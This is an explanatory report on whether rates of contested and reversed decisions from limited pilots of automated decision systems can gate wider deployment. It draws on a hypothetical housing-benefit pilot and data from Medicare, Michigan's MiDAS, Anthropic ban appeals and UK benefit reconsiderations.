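# Contest and Reversal Rates from Limited Pilots as a Deployment Gate

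## What contest and reversal rates measure

Governments, insurers and online platforms use software to make decisions about individual people, such as whether to keep paying a benefit, approve a treatment or close an account. Before switching on such an automated decision system for everyone, its operator can run a pilot, a limited deployment on real cases, to help decide whether to use it more widely. The pilot has a deployment gate if the operator fixes in advance which results will let the system expand and which will hold or stop it.

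A deployment gate could depend on how many people in the pilot formally challenged decisions about them, and how many of them won. An operator with an appeals process already has this record. Whether it validly measures safety is harder to determine, and depends largely on which of several similar rates the operator computes from it and whether the operator uses that rate to justify expanding the deployment or stopping it.

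### One decision in a pilot of 2,000 people

Suppose a city pays housing benefit and wants software to find recipients who no longer qualify. It tries a system on 2,000 recipients. The system compares each person's file with tax and tenancy records, estimates the probability that the person is ineligible, and stops payment if that probability exceeds a threshold the city chose. It stops 200 payments and continues the other 1,800.

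One of the 200 belongs to a cleaner whose employer reported her annual bonus as monthly pay. She first needs a letter telling her that her payment has stopped, why, and how to object. If the letter reaches her, she has to decide that objecting is worth the trouble, find the form and send it before the deadline. The decision then counts as contested. If a caseworker looks at the payslips she attached and restores the payment, the decision counts as reversed, and someone has to enter a 1 for it in the correct column. If the letter goes to an old address, or she borrows the rent from her sister instead of objecting, or the caseworker trusts the employer's figure, the column holds a 0 and the mistake is not corrected.

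Real appeal channels fail at these points. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) collects earlier findings that US states using algorithms failed to notify people of decisions or gave them too little information about how to appeal. It also cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of the 230 struggled to find instructions or never got an answer. Even working channels have hurdles. A user banned by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company's own Safeguards team then looks into the case.

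### Contestability, and what counts as a wrong decision

Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision, as the cleaner did. The Australian government proposed it in 2019 as a principle for ethical AI, requiring an efficient process by which a person can challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to the proposal and found no consensus on what contestability is, though respondents agreed that it exists to protect individuals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation makes it a legal right for some decisions that software makes alone. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) adds a second purpose, which is to make people more likely to accept power as rightful by offering them a credible second look from an impartial reviewer. Estimating how often a system errs is a by-product of contestability and not part of either purpose.

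Contesting a decision also differs from what computer scientists call recourse. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contesting by the presumption that the decision may be incorrect. Recourse means treating the decision as correct and looking for something the person could change to get a different result. If the cleaner cut her hours until she qualified again, that would be recourse, and the city should not count it as a reversal.

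Their paper also separates two meanings of "correct". Let *y* be 1 if a person is ineligible and 0 if not. A decision is *normatively* correct if it matches *y*. The city cannot observe *y*, so it estimates the probability of ineligibility from facts *x* about the person and stops payment when that probability exceeds its threshold τ. A decision is *epistemically* correct if applying that threshold to the true probability, given accurate facts, would produce the same decision. The decision in the cleaner's case was wrong in both senses, because the system used a false income figure. But a man may qualify even though his file, which is accurate, resembles those of ineligible people. Stopping his payment would then be epistemically correct but normatively wrong, as a result of deciding by threshold. The city may count this as an error or not, but it has to choose for its error rate to have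 a definite meaning.

### Three rates from the record, and one that is missing

Suppose 40 of the 200 people contest and caseworkers reverse 10 of the decisions. The contest rate is contested decisions divided by all decisions that could be contested: 40 out of 200, or 20%. (The 1,800 people whose payments continued have nothing to object to.) The reversal share is reversals divided by contests, 10 out of 40, or 25%. The overall reversal rate is reversals divided by all decisions in the group, contested or not, which gives 10 out of 200, or 5%. When the contest rate and the overall rate share a denominator, the arithmetic is simple:

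overall reversal rate = contest rate × reversal share

The choice of group matters more than it looks. Divided by all 2,000 people, the same ten reversals come to 0.5%.

The error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong by a stated standard. Suppose an all-knowing inspector, which the city does not have, would find 30 of the 200 stops wrong, an error rate of 15%. Every row of the table has the same 200 decisions and the same 30 mistakes, and the rows differ only in what happens afterwards.

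| What happens after the decisions | Contests | Reversals | Contest rate | Reversal share | Overall reversal rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pilot | 40 | 10 | 20% | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| A longer form deters most people | 12 | 6 | 6% | 50% | 3% | 15% |
| A charity helps people object | 100 | 20 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Caseworkers become stricter | 40 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 15% |

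With the longer form, an official would wrongly conclude from the reversal share that the system had got worse, or from the overall rate that it had improved.

Real figures diverge in the same way. US health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment, and some must now publish the outcomes. Select Health's *2025 MEDICAID CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* covers its plan for people on low incomes. The insurer's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* and *2025 MEDICARE-H2246 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* cover two plans under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 editions cover a second example, account bans.

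| | Denials or bans | Appeals | Reversals | Contest rate | Reversal share | Overall reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Health, Medicaid | 1,825 | 1,027 | 461 | 56% | 45% | 25% |
| Select Health, Medicare H1994 | 2,461 | 152 | 147 | 6% | 97% | 6% |
| Select Health, Medicare H2246 | 117 | 8 | 7 | 7% | 88% | 6% |
| Anthropic, Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
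| Anthropic, July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Anthropic, Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The larger Medicare plan looks far worse than the Medicaid plan by reversal share, but far better by the overall rate. The insurer does not state whether software made any of these denials, or whether it counted them before or after appeal. If it counted them after appeal, the Medicaid plan's overall rate drops to about 20% and the larger Medicare plan's stays near 6%, so the order of the two plans does not change. The smaller Medicare plan handled 1,548 non-urgent requests, about the size of the imagined pilot, and received eight appeals. If one appeal had been decided the other way, the plan's reversal share would have changed by more than twelve points.

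The federal rule requires insurers to publish the percentage of requests they approved after appeal, and the reporting template from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, calculates that percentage from appealed requests only. The public therefore gets the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but not the error rate. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* (2026) objects that the published data give no way to assess whether a denial was appropriate under the patient's insurance.

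### Stop rules, go rules and validity

Suppose that before the pilot, the city sets an error budget of 3%, the largest share of wrong stops it will accept. A stop rule halts expansion if reversals exceed 3% of stops, and a go rule expands the system if they don't. An operator could easily write both rules as one line with one threshold, but they need quite different evidence.

In the original pilot, 5% of stops were reversed. If each reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 10 of the 200 decisions were wrong, so the budget was exceeded no matter how many of the 160 people who didn't contest were wrongly stopped. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, develop this argument for content moderation, treating successful appeals as a lower bound on wrongful removals. If the people who appeal are unusual, the bound is looser but still holds. The paper is purely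 theoretical, and the bound depends on conditions, above all that reversals correct real mistakes and are not gestures of goodwill.

Nothing similar helps the go rule. With stricter caseworkers, the overall rate is 2%, well within the budget, so the city would extend the system to everyone even though 15% of its stops are wrong.

Validity therefore has to be judged for a particular rule. The gate is meant to keep a harmful system from spreading, so the figure must track harm both among the people in the pilot and among those who come after them. Even a perfect count of errors would track harm in the pilot only roughly, since a payment restored in two days and a payment restored after an eviction each count as one error. A stop rule requires a bad figure to be a reliable sign of real harm. If it isn't, the city delays a decent system. For a go rule, a good figure must reliably indicate the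 absence of harm, including at a scale nobody has yet tried, or a harmful system can reach everyone.

Anthropic's bans show how much the overall reversal rate can change as volume grows. Bans rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. At the earlier rate, Anthropic would have overturned about 13,000 bans, but it reported 42,000. The 2025 period was not a pilot for 2026, and the totals are not enough to determine why the rate rose. Detection may have become less accurate, reviewers may have become more generous, or the mix of banned users may have changed. Some reversals may also be late rulings on earlier bans, because Anthropic counts by calendar period and does not follow one group of bans to the end.

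### The case for the metric

The usual alternative is for the operator's own experts to re-examine a sample of decisions. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, those experts share a rulebook, a training process and tools with the system they are measuring, so they can miss a mistake in the rulebook. Contests come from people outside that group, though insiders usually conduct the review that follows, which limits the advantage. Reversal rates also take almost no work to calculate, because the operator already has the numbers of decisions made and reversed.

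People who contest decisions also know things that no test set contains. If the city tested its software on its own records, the cleaner's false income figure would be in the test, and quite possibly in the answer key too, so the system would be marked correct for stopping her rent. Freiesleben and colleagues list false information about the person and overlooked evidence among the grounds that should lead a decision maker to reverse by its own standards. The affected person is often best placed to point out either. A gate would also let these challenges have some effect beyond the single case, which is close to Abiri's call for remedies that repair the rules as well as the outcomes.

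A pilot should reveal gross failures even if few wrongly accused people object and reviewers reject many valid objections. Michigan's MiDAS system tagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and roughly 85% of the tags were false, according to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. If the state had first piloted the system until it had tagged 2,000 claims, about 1,700 of the tags would have been false. If one in ten of the wrongly accused had objected and reviewers had sided with only half of those, the pilot would still have produced 85 reversals, or 4.25% of the tags, which is enough to trigger a 3% stop rule.

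The same essay argues that complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture, because people with money and education are more likely to appeal and human reviewers may overturn correct decisions. It favors mandatory audits of the whole tool over reliance on individual appeals. Most of these objections count against go rules, under which silence from people who cannot manage an appeal looks like success. Mistaken reversals are a problem for stop rules too.

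### Existing uses, and the missing gate

Regulators already use reversal rates to judge the quality of decisions. In England, the criteria in the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Improving planning performance* (2024) allow the minister to designate a local planning authority as underperforming if appeals overturn more than 10% of all its decisions on applications. The ministry assesses two years of decisions and waits another nine months for appeals to finish. In most cases, applicants to a designated authority can apply to the national Planning Inspectorate instead. The threshold is more lenient than it appears because the denominator includes approvals, which applicants have little reason to appeal. An authority that refuses one application in ten could lose an appeal on every refusal and still not exceed the threshold.

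Medicare has applied a similar figure to the contractors who look for improper payments. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) describes a 2015 requirement under which the agency could cut back or halt a contractor's reviews if 10% or more of its decisions were overturned at the first level of appeal. But the American Hospital Association (2026) reports that CMS is removing appeals measures from its star ratings of private Medicare plans, along with other measures that concern administrative processes or do not help patients tell plans apart. The law firm Reed Smith lists "Reviewing Appeals Decisions" among the measures CMS is dropping from the 2029 ratings.

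No laboratory, company or government appears to have published a gate that expands or halts a pilot of an automated system according to a contest or reversal rate fixed beforehand, though one may exist in internal documents. The English planning rule sets a threshold and a consequence, but it applies to human decisions by established authorities and can only trigger a halt, not an expansion. Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot uses audits to judge accuracy, and under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* a contractor loses only its payment for the case when an appeal succeeds. The EU's Digital Services Act, under which users have contested some 165 million moderation decisions, requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, but Agarwal and colleagues find no requirement to set a target in advance.

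The closest example from a company is YouTube's July 2025 announcement that it would use machine learning to estimate the ages of a "small set of users" in the United States and monitor the results closely before expanding. Adults misclassified as minors could correct the mistake with a credit card or government ID. In the announcement, YouTube did not specify how many corrections would stop the expansion.

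## Which wrong decisions get contested

In the hypothetical housing pilot, the software wrongly stopped 30 payments and caseworkers restored 10 of them. Caseworkers may have rejected valid objections from some of the other 20 people, and others may never have objected. An appeals record contains only the mistakes that someone noticed and contested, so how well it works as a deployment gate depends on how many mistakes are contested and whether they resemble the uncontested ones.

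### Five steps from a mistake to a contest

A person who could win a contest will object only if she learns of the decision, recognises that it is wrong, knows how to object, has the time and money to do so, and expects a good enough chance of winning. If four in five of the people who reach each step get past it, only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%) object, though no single step would look broken to the operator.

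Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused unemployment claimants of fraud, shows how wrong decisions go uncontested. According to the Michigan League for Public Policy, the notices gave no reason for the accusation, and some workers learned of it only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

Claimants who did read the notice could still miss the mistake. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of reversals to quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. Employers reported pay by the quarter but people claimed benefits by the week, so someone who worked in January and was unemployed in March could seem to have been earning while claiming. To spot this, the claimant would have had to guess how the agency calculated weekly pay.

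People can't easily contest a decision they know is wrong if they don't know where to send the objection. US rules require many health plans to give specific reasons for a denial and describe the appeal procedure in language the patient can understand. Yet in a 2023 survey cited by the benefits broker NFP, few people appealed and many didn't understand how to.

Contesting a decision can also take money and time. One man won his case after hiring a lawyer with $2,000 he had set aside for taxes (Michigan Public, 2015). In FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a participant in the hearings described people taking time off work to attend in person, only to have the case dismissed when they arrived. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

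Someone who gets this far still has to decide whether objecting is worth it. If objecting costs a day's pay and the disputed sum is three days' pay, it makes financial sense only when the chance of winning is better than one in three. Small mistakes will therefore go uncontested more often than large ones, even when they are just as obvious. People who assume that the computer must be right will also object less often.

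### What the letter has to reveal

The operator writes the letter, so it partly controls how many people recognise a mistake. One popular approach is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. The cleaner's letter might state that her payment would have continued if her monthly income had been a fifth lower. She could easily conclude that she earns too much and cut her hours. If the letter instead listed the income figure and its source, her employer, she could see that someone had recorded her bonus as monthly pay.

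Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They also point out that developers and authorities are responsible for showing that a model is reliable overall, but a person contesting a decision has to detect the error themselves. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own "what if" cases on the model.

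Freiesleben and colleagues are more pessimistic about the standard explanation methods. Suppose an explanation implied that the cleaner would have been *more* likely to keep her housing benefit if she had earned slightly more. That absurd result would be a good reason to think that the model is wrong about people like her, but its decision about her could still be right. Besides false data and overlooked evidence, they accept predictive multiplicity as a ground for reversal, meaning that other models with equally good support give different results for the same person. A benefit recipient can't train rival models, so she would depend on the operator to tell her if their results differed.

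Neither paper estimates how many more people would contest if they got better letters. But an operator that leaves the income figure out of its letters should expect fewer successful contests than one that includes it, even if both use identical software. Under a go rule, that makes it easier for the operator with the less informative letters to expand.

### Michigan's unappealed fraud findings

Michigan is unusual because the state later reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, and in another 62,784 the person had never appealed, so about 7% of these findings had gone through an appeal.

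Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. A go rule would have counted these roughly 44,000 reversed findings as successes because no one had appealed them. The 93% error rate reported by the Associated Press (2017) comes from an earlier batch, in which reviewers reversed 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The 85% figure is better because it covers all the unappealed computer-only findings.

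It is still the agency's own figure, produced under heavy public criticism, and "wrong" has a narrow meaning here. In most of the reversals, the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. This may also help explain why people did not contest the decisions, since a claimant who knew about the overpayment could have thought the whole notice was correct.

These numbers weaken the earlier argument that a small pilot would have caught MiDAS. That calculation used higher contest and reversal rates. At Michigan's actual appeal rate, 2,000 fraud findings would have led to about 146 appeals. In the year to September 2016, the state's administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions they heard. At that rate, the pilot would have produced about 60 reversals. That is 3.0% of the findings, almost exactly the stop rule's threshold, so a system that was wrong about 85% of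 the time might have passed.

The 41% figure covers all case types and could be too low for fraud. FOX 17 reports that a state audit found judges sided with the agency in only 21% of non-fraud cases. If claimants won the other 79%, and fraud appeals had the same results, the pilot's rate would have been 5.8%. The stop rule would probably have worked at that rate, but a safety check on a system this bad shouldn't depend on which of two appeal statistics applies.

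### Why 80.7% and 13% are both correct

Patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, have more help than Michigan's claimants did, because their doctors and hospitals can appeal for them. Even so, few denials are contested. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million requests that insurers denied fully or partly. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That is 115 contests and 93 reversals for every 1,000 denials.

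HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) sampled denials rather than appeals, drawing at random from those that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts checked 247 eligible prior authorization cases against Medicare's rules, and physicians examined the medical records where necessary. The report estimated that 13% of the denied requests met the coverage rules and were therefore wrongly denied.

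Appeals overturned 80.7% of the denials that people contested, while auditors estimated that 13% of all denials were wrong by Medicare's standard. If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones were overturned, 807 in every 1,000 denials would be wrong, about six times the auditors' estimate. The two figures come from different years, but a gap that large is mostly due to which denials people chose to appeal.

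Of the 130 wrong denials per 1,000 in the audit, insurers had reversed about 30 within three months, or 3% of all denials, and had left about 100 in place. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone had appealed, so the remaining mistakes survived because nobody appealed them in time. But the 3% probably rests on fewer than ten cases, so it would be unwise to expect the same elsewhere.

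Some reversals also overturn denials that were correct when the insurer made them. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the necessary paperwork. The 2019 figures are weak evidence of this. Patients and providers appealed 7.5% of denials that year and won more than 80% of the time, which comes to at least 60 reversals per 1,000 denials. The auditors' 3% accounts for only 30 of these. The comparison is rough, because the audit covered one week of denials with a three-month follow-up, and with so few cases the true rate could be nearly twice the auditors' 3%.

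The 13% figure also depends on the standard chosen. Some insurers had applied their own clinical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, and the inspector general could not determine whether CMS would have allowed all of these criteria.

Newer figures leave out the contest rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 reversal share at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, so it doesn't establish that the Medicare Advantage share fell from 80.7%.

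The European Union has published the largest count, but it provides even less information about errors. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal channels. The announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions, so readers can't calculate a contest rate or an overall reversal rate from it.

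### Routine audits of denied unemployment claims

The US Labor Department does every year for unemployment insurance what the inspector general did for one week. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes the programme. For each state, auditors randomly sample at least 150 denials in each of three categories: too little past earnings, the reason the job ended, and continuing requirements such as looking for work. They read the file, interview people again and collect new data, so they can catch a false wage record that rereading the file would miss. Over ten years, between 9% and 19% of denials were improper.

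In 2023, 11% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper nationwide, but the rate was 26% in California and 35% in Georgia.

The same data show that errors can cluster in cases that have already had attention, but also occur elsewhere. Where a state had reconsidered a worker's earnings without applying an alternative earnings period, 56% of the denials were improper, compared with 6% where it had not reconsidered them at all. But the group without reconsideration was more than nine times as large, and it contained 37% of all the improper earnings denials. Reconsideration differs from a contest, though O'Rourke suggests that a worker can prompt reconsideration by catching an employer's mistake.

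The U.S. Department of Labor also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out improper denials that the agency or an appeal had corrected before the audit finished. The difference between the two rates is the share of denials that were wrong but got fixed. The operator of a pilot needs this same information, and could get it by auditing a random sample of the pilot's decisions and recording, for each wrong one, whether the person contested it. Agarwal and colleagues note that the department has kept linked records of this kind since 2001.

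### The theory of dispute selection

Legal scholars have long known that the cases people pursue are a poor sample of all disputes. The standard theory comes from George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant each estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial. Call these estimates *P*ₚ and *P*_d, and let *J* be the sum at stake. The plaintiff will accept any settlement worth more than *P*ₚ*J* minus her trial costs. The defendant will pay up to *P*_d*J* plus his. If settling is free, they fail to find a deal, and go to trial, only when

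(*P*ₚ − *P*_d) × *J* > *C*

where *C* is both sides' trial costs added together. With 10,000 at stake and combined costs of 3,000, their estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points.

When the facts clearly favour one side, both sides see it and settle. The disputes that reach trial are mostly close ones, in which small errors of judgment can leave both sides optimistic. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the disputes that still go to trial cluster near the legal dividing line, and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%. This holds whether plaintiffs deserved to win 10% or 90% of the original disputes.

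The 50% result depends on strong assumptions. Both sides must know the legal standard and make unbiased errors of similar size. They must have equal amounts to gain or lose, and they must settle whenever a deal would benefit both. Theodore Eisenberg's *Testing the Selection Effect* (1990) found that success rates in US federal civil trials differed between types of case and were often far from 50%. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996), Steven Shavell showed that when one side has private information, the model can produce any win rate. Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argued in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that win rates usually still change when the legal standard changes, so they carry some information.

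Automated decisions about individuals fit Priest and Klein's assumptions badly. The cleaner's rent matters far more to her than one payment matters to the city, the city knows how its software works, and nobody bargains before she objects. First-level appeals also mix settlements with judgments. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that some insurers may reverse their denials to avoid that review. Priest and Klein would call this a settlement, but it appears in the record as a reversal.

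The same analysis gives some support to the looser idea that people's choices about what to contest shape the reversal share. It covers three kinds of care after a hospital stay. The payments below are average amounts per stay in traditional Medicare, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Type of care | Average payment | Denial rate | Contest rate | Reversal share | Overall reversal rate |
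|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | $43,000 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | $24,000 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | $16,000 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

People contest more often and win less often when more money is at stake, as we would expect if high stakes encouraged weaker appeals. The reversal shares differ enormously, but the overall rates are fairly close. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the HHS Office of Inspector General report that supplies the nursing-facility figures, cites the 95% as a reason for concern about the denials that nobody appealed. That concern is reasonable, but the 95% doesn't measure how many of those denials were wrong.

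Three rows are too few to establish a general rule, and other figures show the opposite pattern. On the insurance marketplaces, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest contest rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal share (51%). So a low contest rate doesn't mean that people contested only the strongest cases.

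There is also little sign that reversal rates naturally settle near 50%. Independent dispute bodies in the EU overturned 52% of the platform decisions in cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but other figures range from about a third to 95%. An operator therefore can't calculate its error rate by applying a standard correction for selection to its reversal rate.

### Who contests less

When some people are less likely than others to contest a mistake, reversal rates hide a larger share of the mistakes made about them. Suppose 100 of the city's 200 stops affect people who find official letters easy, and 10 of these stops are wrong. Five of those 10 people object and win. The other 100 stops affect people who struggle with such letters, and 20 of these are wrong, but only two of those 20 people object, and both win. The reversal rate is 5% for the first group and 2% for the second.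 The city would conclude that its software works better for the second group, when it makes twice as many mistakes about them.

The Psyche essay expects richer people to appeal more often than poorer people. That is plausible, and the legal fees and days off work in Michigan also suggest it, but the essay offers no data on who appeals.

Select Health's figures appear to show the reverse, since its plan for people on low incomes had by far the highest contest rate. This is possibly because providers file many of the appeals, in which case the rate depends as much on the hospital's billing office as on the patient. Contest rates at the large Medicare Advantage insurers ranged from 1.6% to 19.9%, which also suggests that institutions matter a great deal. Income alone is not enough to predict which group's errors will go uncontested. To find out, a city would have to audit a random sample of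 decisions and compare the groups' contest rates for those found to be wrong.

### Errors that produce no contest

Even a perfect appeals channel would miss some errors, including decisions that wrongly favour the person concerned. If 90 of the 1,800 people whose housing payments continued were ineligible, none of them would have reason to complain. Psyche makes the same point about the exam grades that algorithms assigned in 2020. Students would probably challenge grades that were too low, but those with inflated grades would keep them, so appeals would only partly correct any bias towards wealthy schools.

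A gate based on reversals therefore favours lenient systems. If the city required a higher probability of ineligibility before its software stopped a payment, the software would stop fewer payments and caseworkers would have fewer to restore, but the city would also pay more people who don't qualify. That may be a good trade for housing benefit, but when software decides which violent threats to remove from a platform, lenient mistakes leave up threats that harm people.

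Those victims are third parties, so an appeals process for authors doesn't cover them, but they can sometimes report the post. Agarwal and colleagues show that such reports give a minimum count of missed violations, however few people report, if the platform later removes the post under the same evidence and policy. But somebody has to see the post and object to it, and the members of a private group that shares threats may do neither.

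Other decisions are hidden from the people they affect, so a shorter appeal form wouldn't help those people. The EU's rules let users challenge "shadow bans", where a platform makes someone's posts less visible without telling them, but a user who gets fewer replies than usual can't easily tell whether a shadow ban is the cause. If software rejects a job applicant before a person reads her CV, she may hear nothing.

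Auditors can find wrong decisions that no one has noticed or contested. In unemployment insurance, the Labor Department samples claims that states paid and claims they denied, so it also finds errors in claimants' favor, which claimants have little reason to contest.

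## Why a contested decision is reversed or upheld

When someone contests a decision, a reviewer decides whether to change it. Unlike the all-knowing inspector in the housing example, this reviewer can be wrong, so some reversals may not correct mistakes and some upheld decisions may not have been right. If the operator gave its reviewers more time or different instructions, the reversal share could double with no change to the software. Something like this seems to have happened with UK disability benefits in 2019.

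### Five reasons for a reversal

The cleaner won because she sent payslips the city had never seen. Other people could win for different reasons, but the city would still record each win as a 1.

| Reason | Example from the housing pilot | Was the original decision wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the original evidence | The payslips were already in the file, and the software ignored them | Yes |
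| New evidence | The cleaner sends payslips that the city did not have | Yes, though the software may have handled its data correctly |
| More lenient standard | The rules exclude people who live "mostly" elsewhere, and the caseworker reads "mostly" more generously than the software's designers did | Unclear |
| Policy change | The council raises the income limit before the caseworker sees the case | Not when the software made it |
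| Goodwill concession | The caseworker restores a small payment because arguing about it would cost more | Unknown, because nobody checked |

The city should decide before the pilot which of these count as errors, and caseworkers should record a reason for each reversal. Counting only the first row would leave out the cleaner, who still lost her rent money. But if the city counted every row, it might halt a good system because the council changed its income limit halfway through the pilot.

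Some reversals don't fit neatly into one row. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) describes a Supreme Court judgment of July 2019 that changed how the UK government assesses a disability benefit. Staff who had followed the earlier guidance had not made a mistake, but courts interpret law that already exists, so a claimant who had been refused the benefit could fairly argue that the decision was wrong from the start.

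### The 2019 change in UK reconsiderations

The benefit in that judgment, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), helps people with the extra costs of a long-term illness or disability. Officials rather than software decide claims, but the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens when people contest them. A health professional assesses the claimant and recommends a score, and a DWP case manager makes the decision. A claimant who scores eight points for daily living or for mobility gets the standard payment, and one who scores twelve gets a higher payment. A claimant who disagrees with the decision must first ask DWP for a "mandatory reconsideration" and can then appeal to an independent tribunal.

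DWP's reviewers changed around 20% of the PIP decisions they reconsidered until mid-2018, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. During that period, the department also had a measure of 80% of decisions upheld. In 2019 staff began contacting claimants during the reconsideration to ask for more oral or written evidence. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2021) reports that the share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January 2019 to 40% that December, a figure the department later revised to 39%.

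Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), which supports people whose health limits their ability to work, showed a similar pattern. The table uses figures JUSTICE collected for both benefits.

| Month | PIP reconsiderations that changed the award | ESA reconsiderations that changed the award |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 23% | 23% |
| December 2019 | 40% | 51% |
| April 2020 | 57% | 82% |
| January 2021 | 52% | 69% |

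The pandemic makes the figures after February 2020 hard to interpret. DWP suspended face-to-face assessments in March, and the ESA share rose from 54% in February to 82% in April. Yet DWP's *ESA* (2020) notes that most of April's reconsiderations were for claims made before the pandemic, so a sudden drop in the quality of the original decisions probably did not cause the rise. Reviewers may have been more generous in an emergency or dealt with the strongest cases first.

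The ESA reversal share also rose while fewer people won. Reviewers made 1,100 decisions in April 2020, 86% fewer than a year earlier. The published shares imply that they changed roughly 2,100 awards in April 2019 and 900 in April 2020. The rise in the reversal share would have triggered a stop rule based on it, even though the results would have looked better under a rule based on the number of reversals.

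### Could the initial decisions have changed instead?

The reversal share can also rise because the initial decisions get worse, or because people contest a different mix of them. DWP attributes a July 2021 spike to a change in the mix. It had temporarily given claimants three months instead of one to return a form. When it went back to one month, an unusually large number of people missed the deadline and automatically lost their claims. Many of them asked for a reconsideration, and the share of changed awards rose sharply.

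It's possible to check roughly whether the mix could explain 2019 as well. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that reviewers changed 16% of the initial decisions that followed an assessment and that people contested. Suppose they reversed half of the refusals over missing forms. To raise the overall share from 23% to 39% without any change in the reviewers, missing-form cases would have had to grow from about a fifth of all contests to two thirds within a year. DWP mentions no such surge, and attributes the 2019 rise to the new practice. (The 16% comes from 2021 to 2025, so this is only a rough check.)

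A change in the mix of decisions can't fully explain the rise for ESA. In April 2020 reviewers changed 78% of contested decisions that people were fit for work, 81% of those about the type of support, and 94% of those about missed appointments or paperwork. Any mix of these would give an overall share of at least 78%, so reviewers must have become more likely to reverse decisions of the same kind. DWP's *ESA* (2021) still advises reading the rise alongside the fall in cases and the arrival of Universal Credit, which replaced ESA for most new claimants. The ESA share had also started rising in 2018, before the new practice.

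Northern Ireland, where a separate department runs PIP, also provides a rough comparison. That department changed only about 30% of awards on reconsideration, according to JUSTICE, when DWP was changing about half. The initial decisions may have differed too, because different staff made them. The Supreme Court judgment in mid-2019 could also have contributed to the PIP rise. The new practice is still the most likely main cause, but the published statistics don't compare reviewers who contacted claimants with reviewers who didn't.

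The later decline complicates the case. The PIP share was still 49% in October 2021, but it fell until mid-2022 and was 26% in the three months to April 2026. The practice officially continued throughout. In *Personal Independence Payment*, the minister Timms (2025) told Parliament that decision makers still had extra time to contact claimants. Missing forms don't explain the fall either, because it also occurred among contested decisions that had followed an assessment. Reviewers changed 43% of those made in spring 2021 but only about 11% of those made in late 2024.

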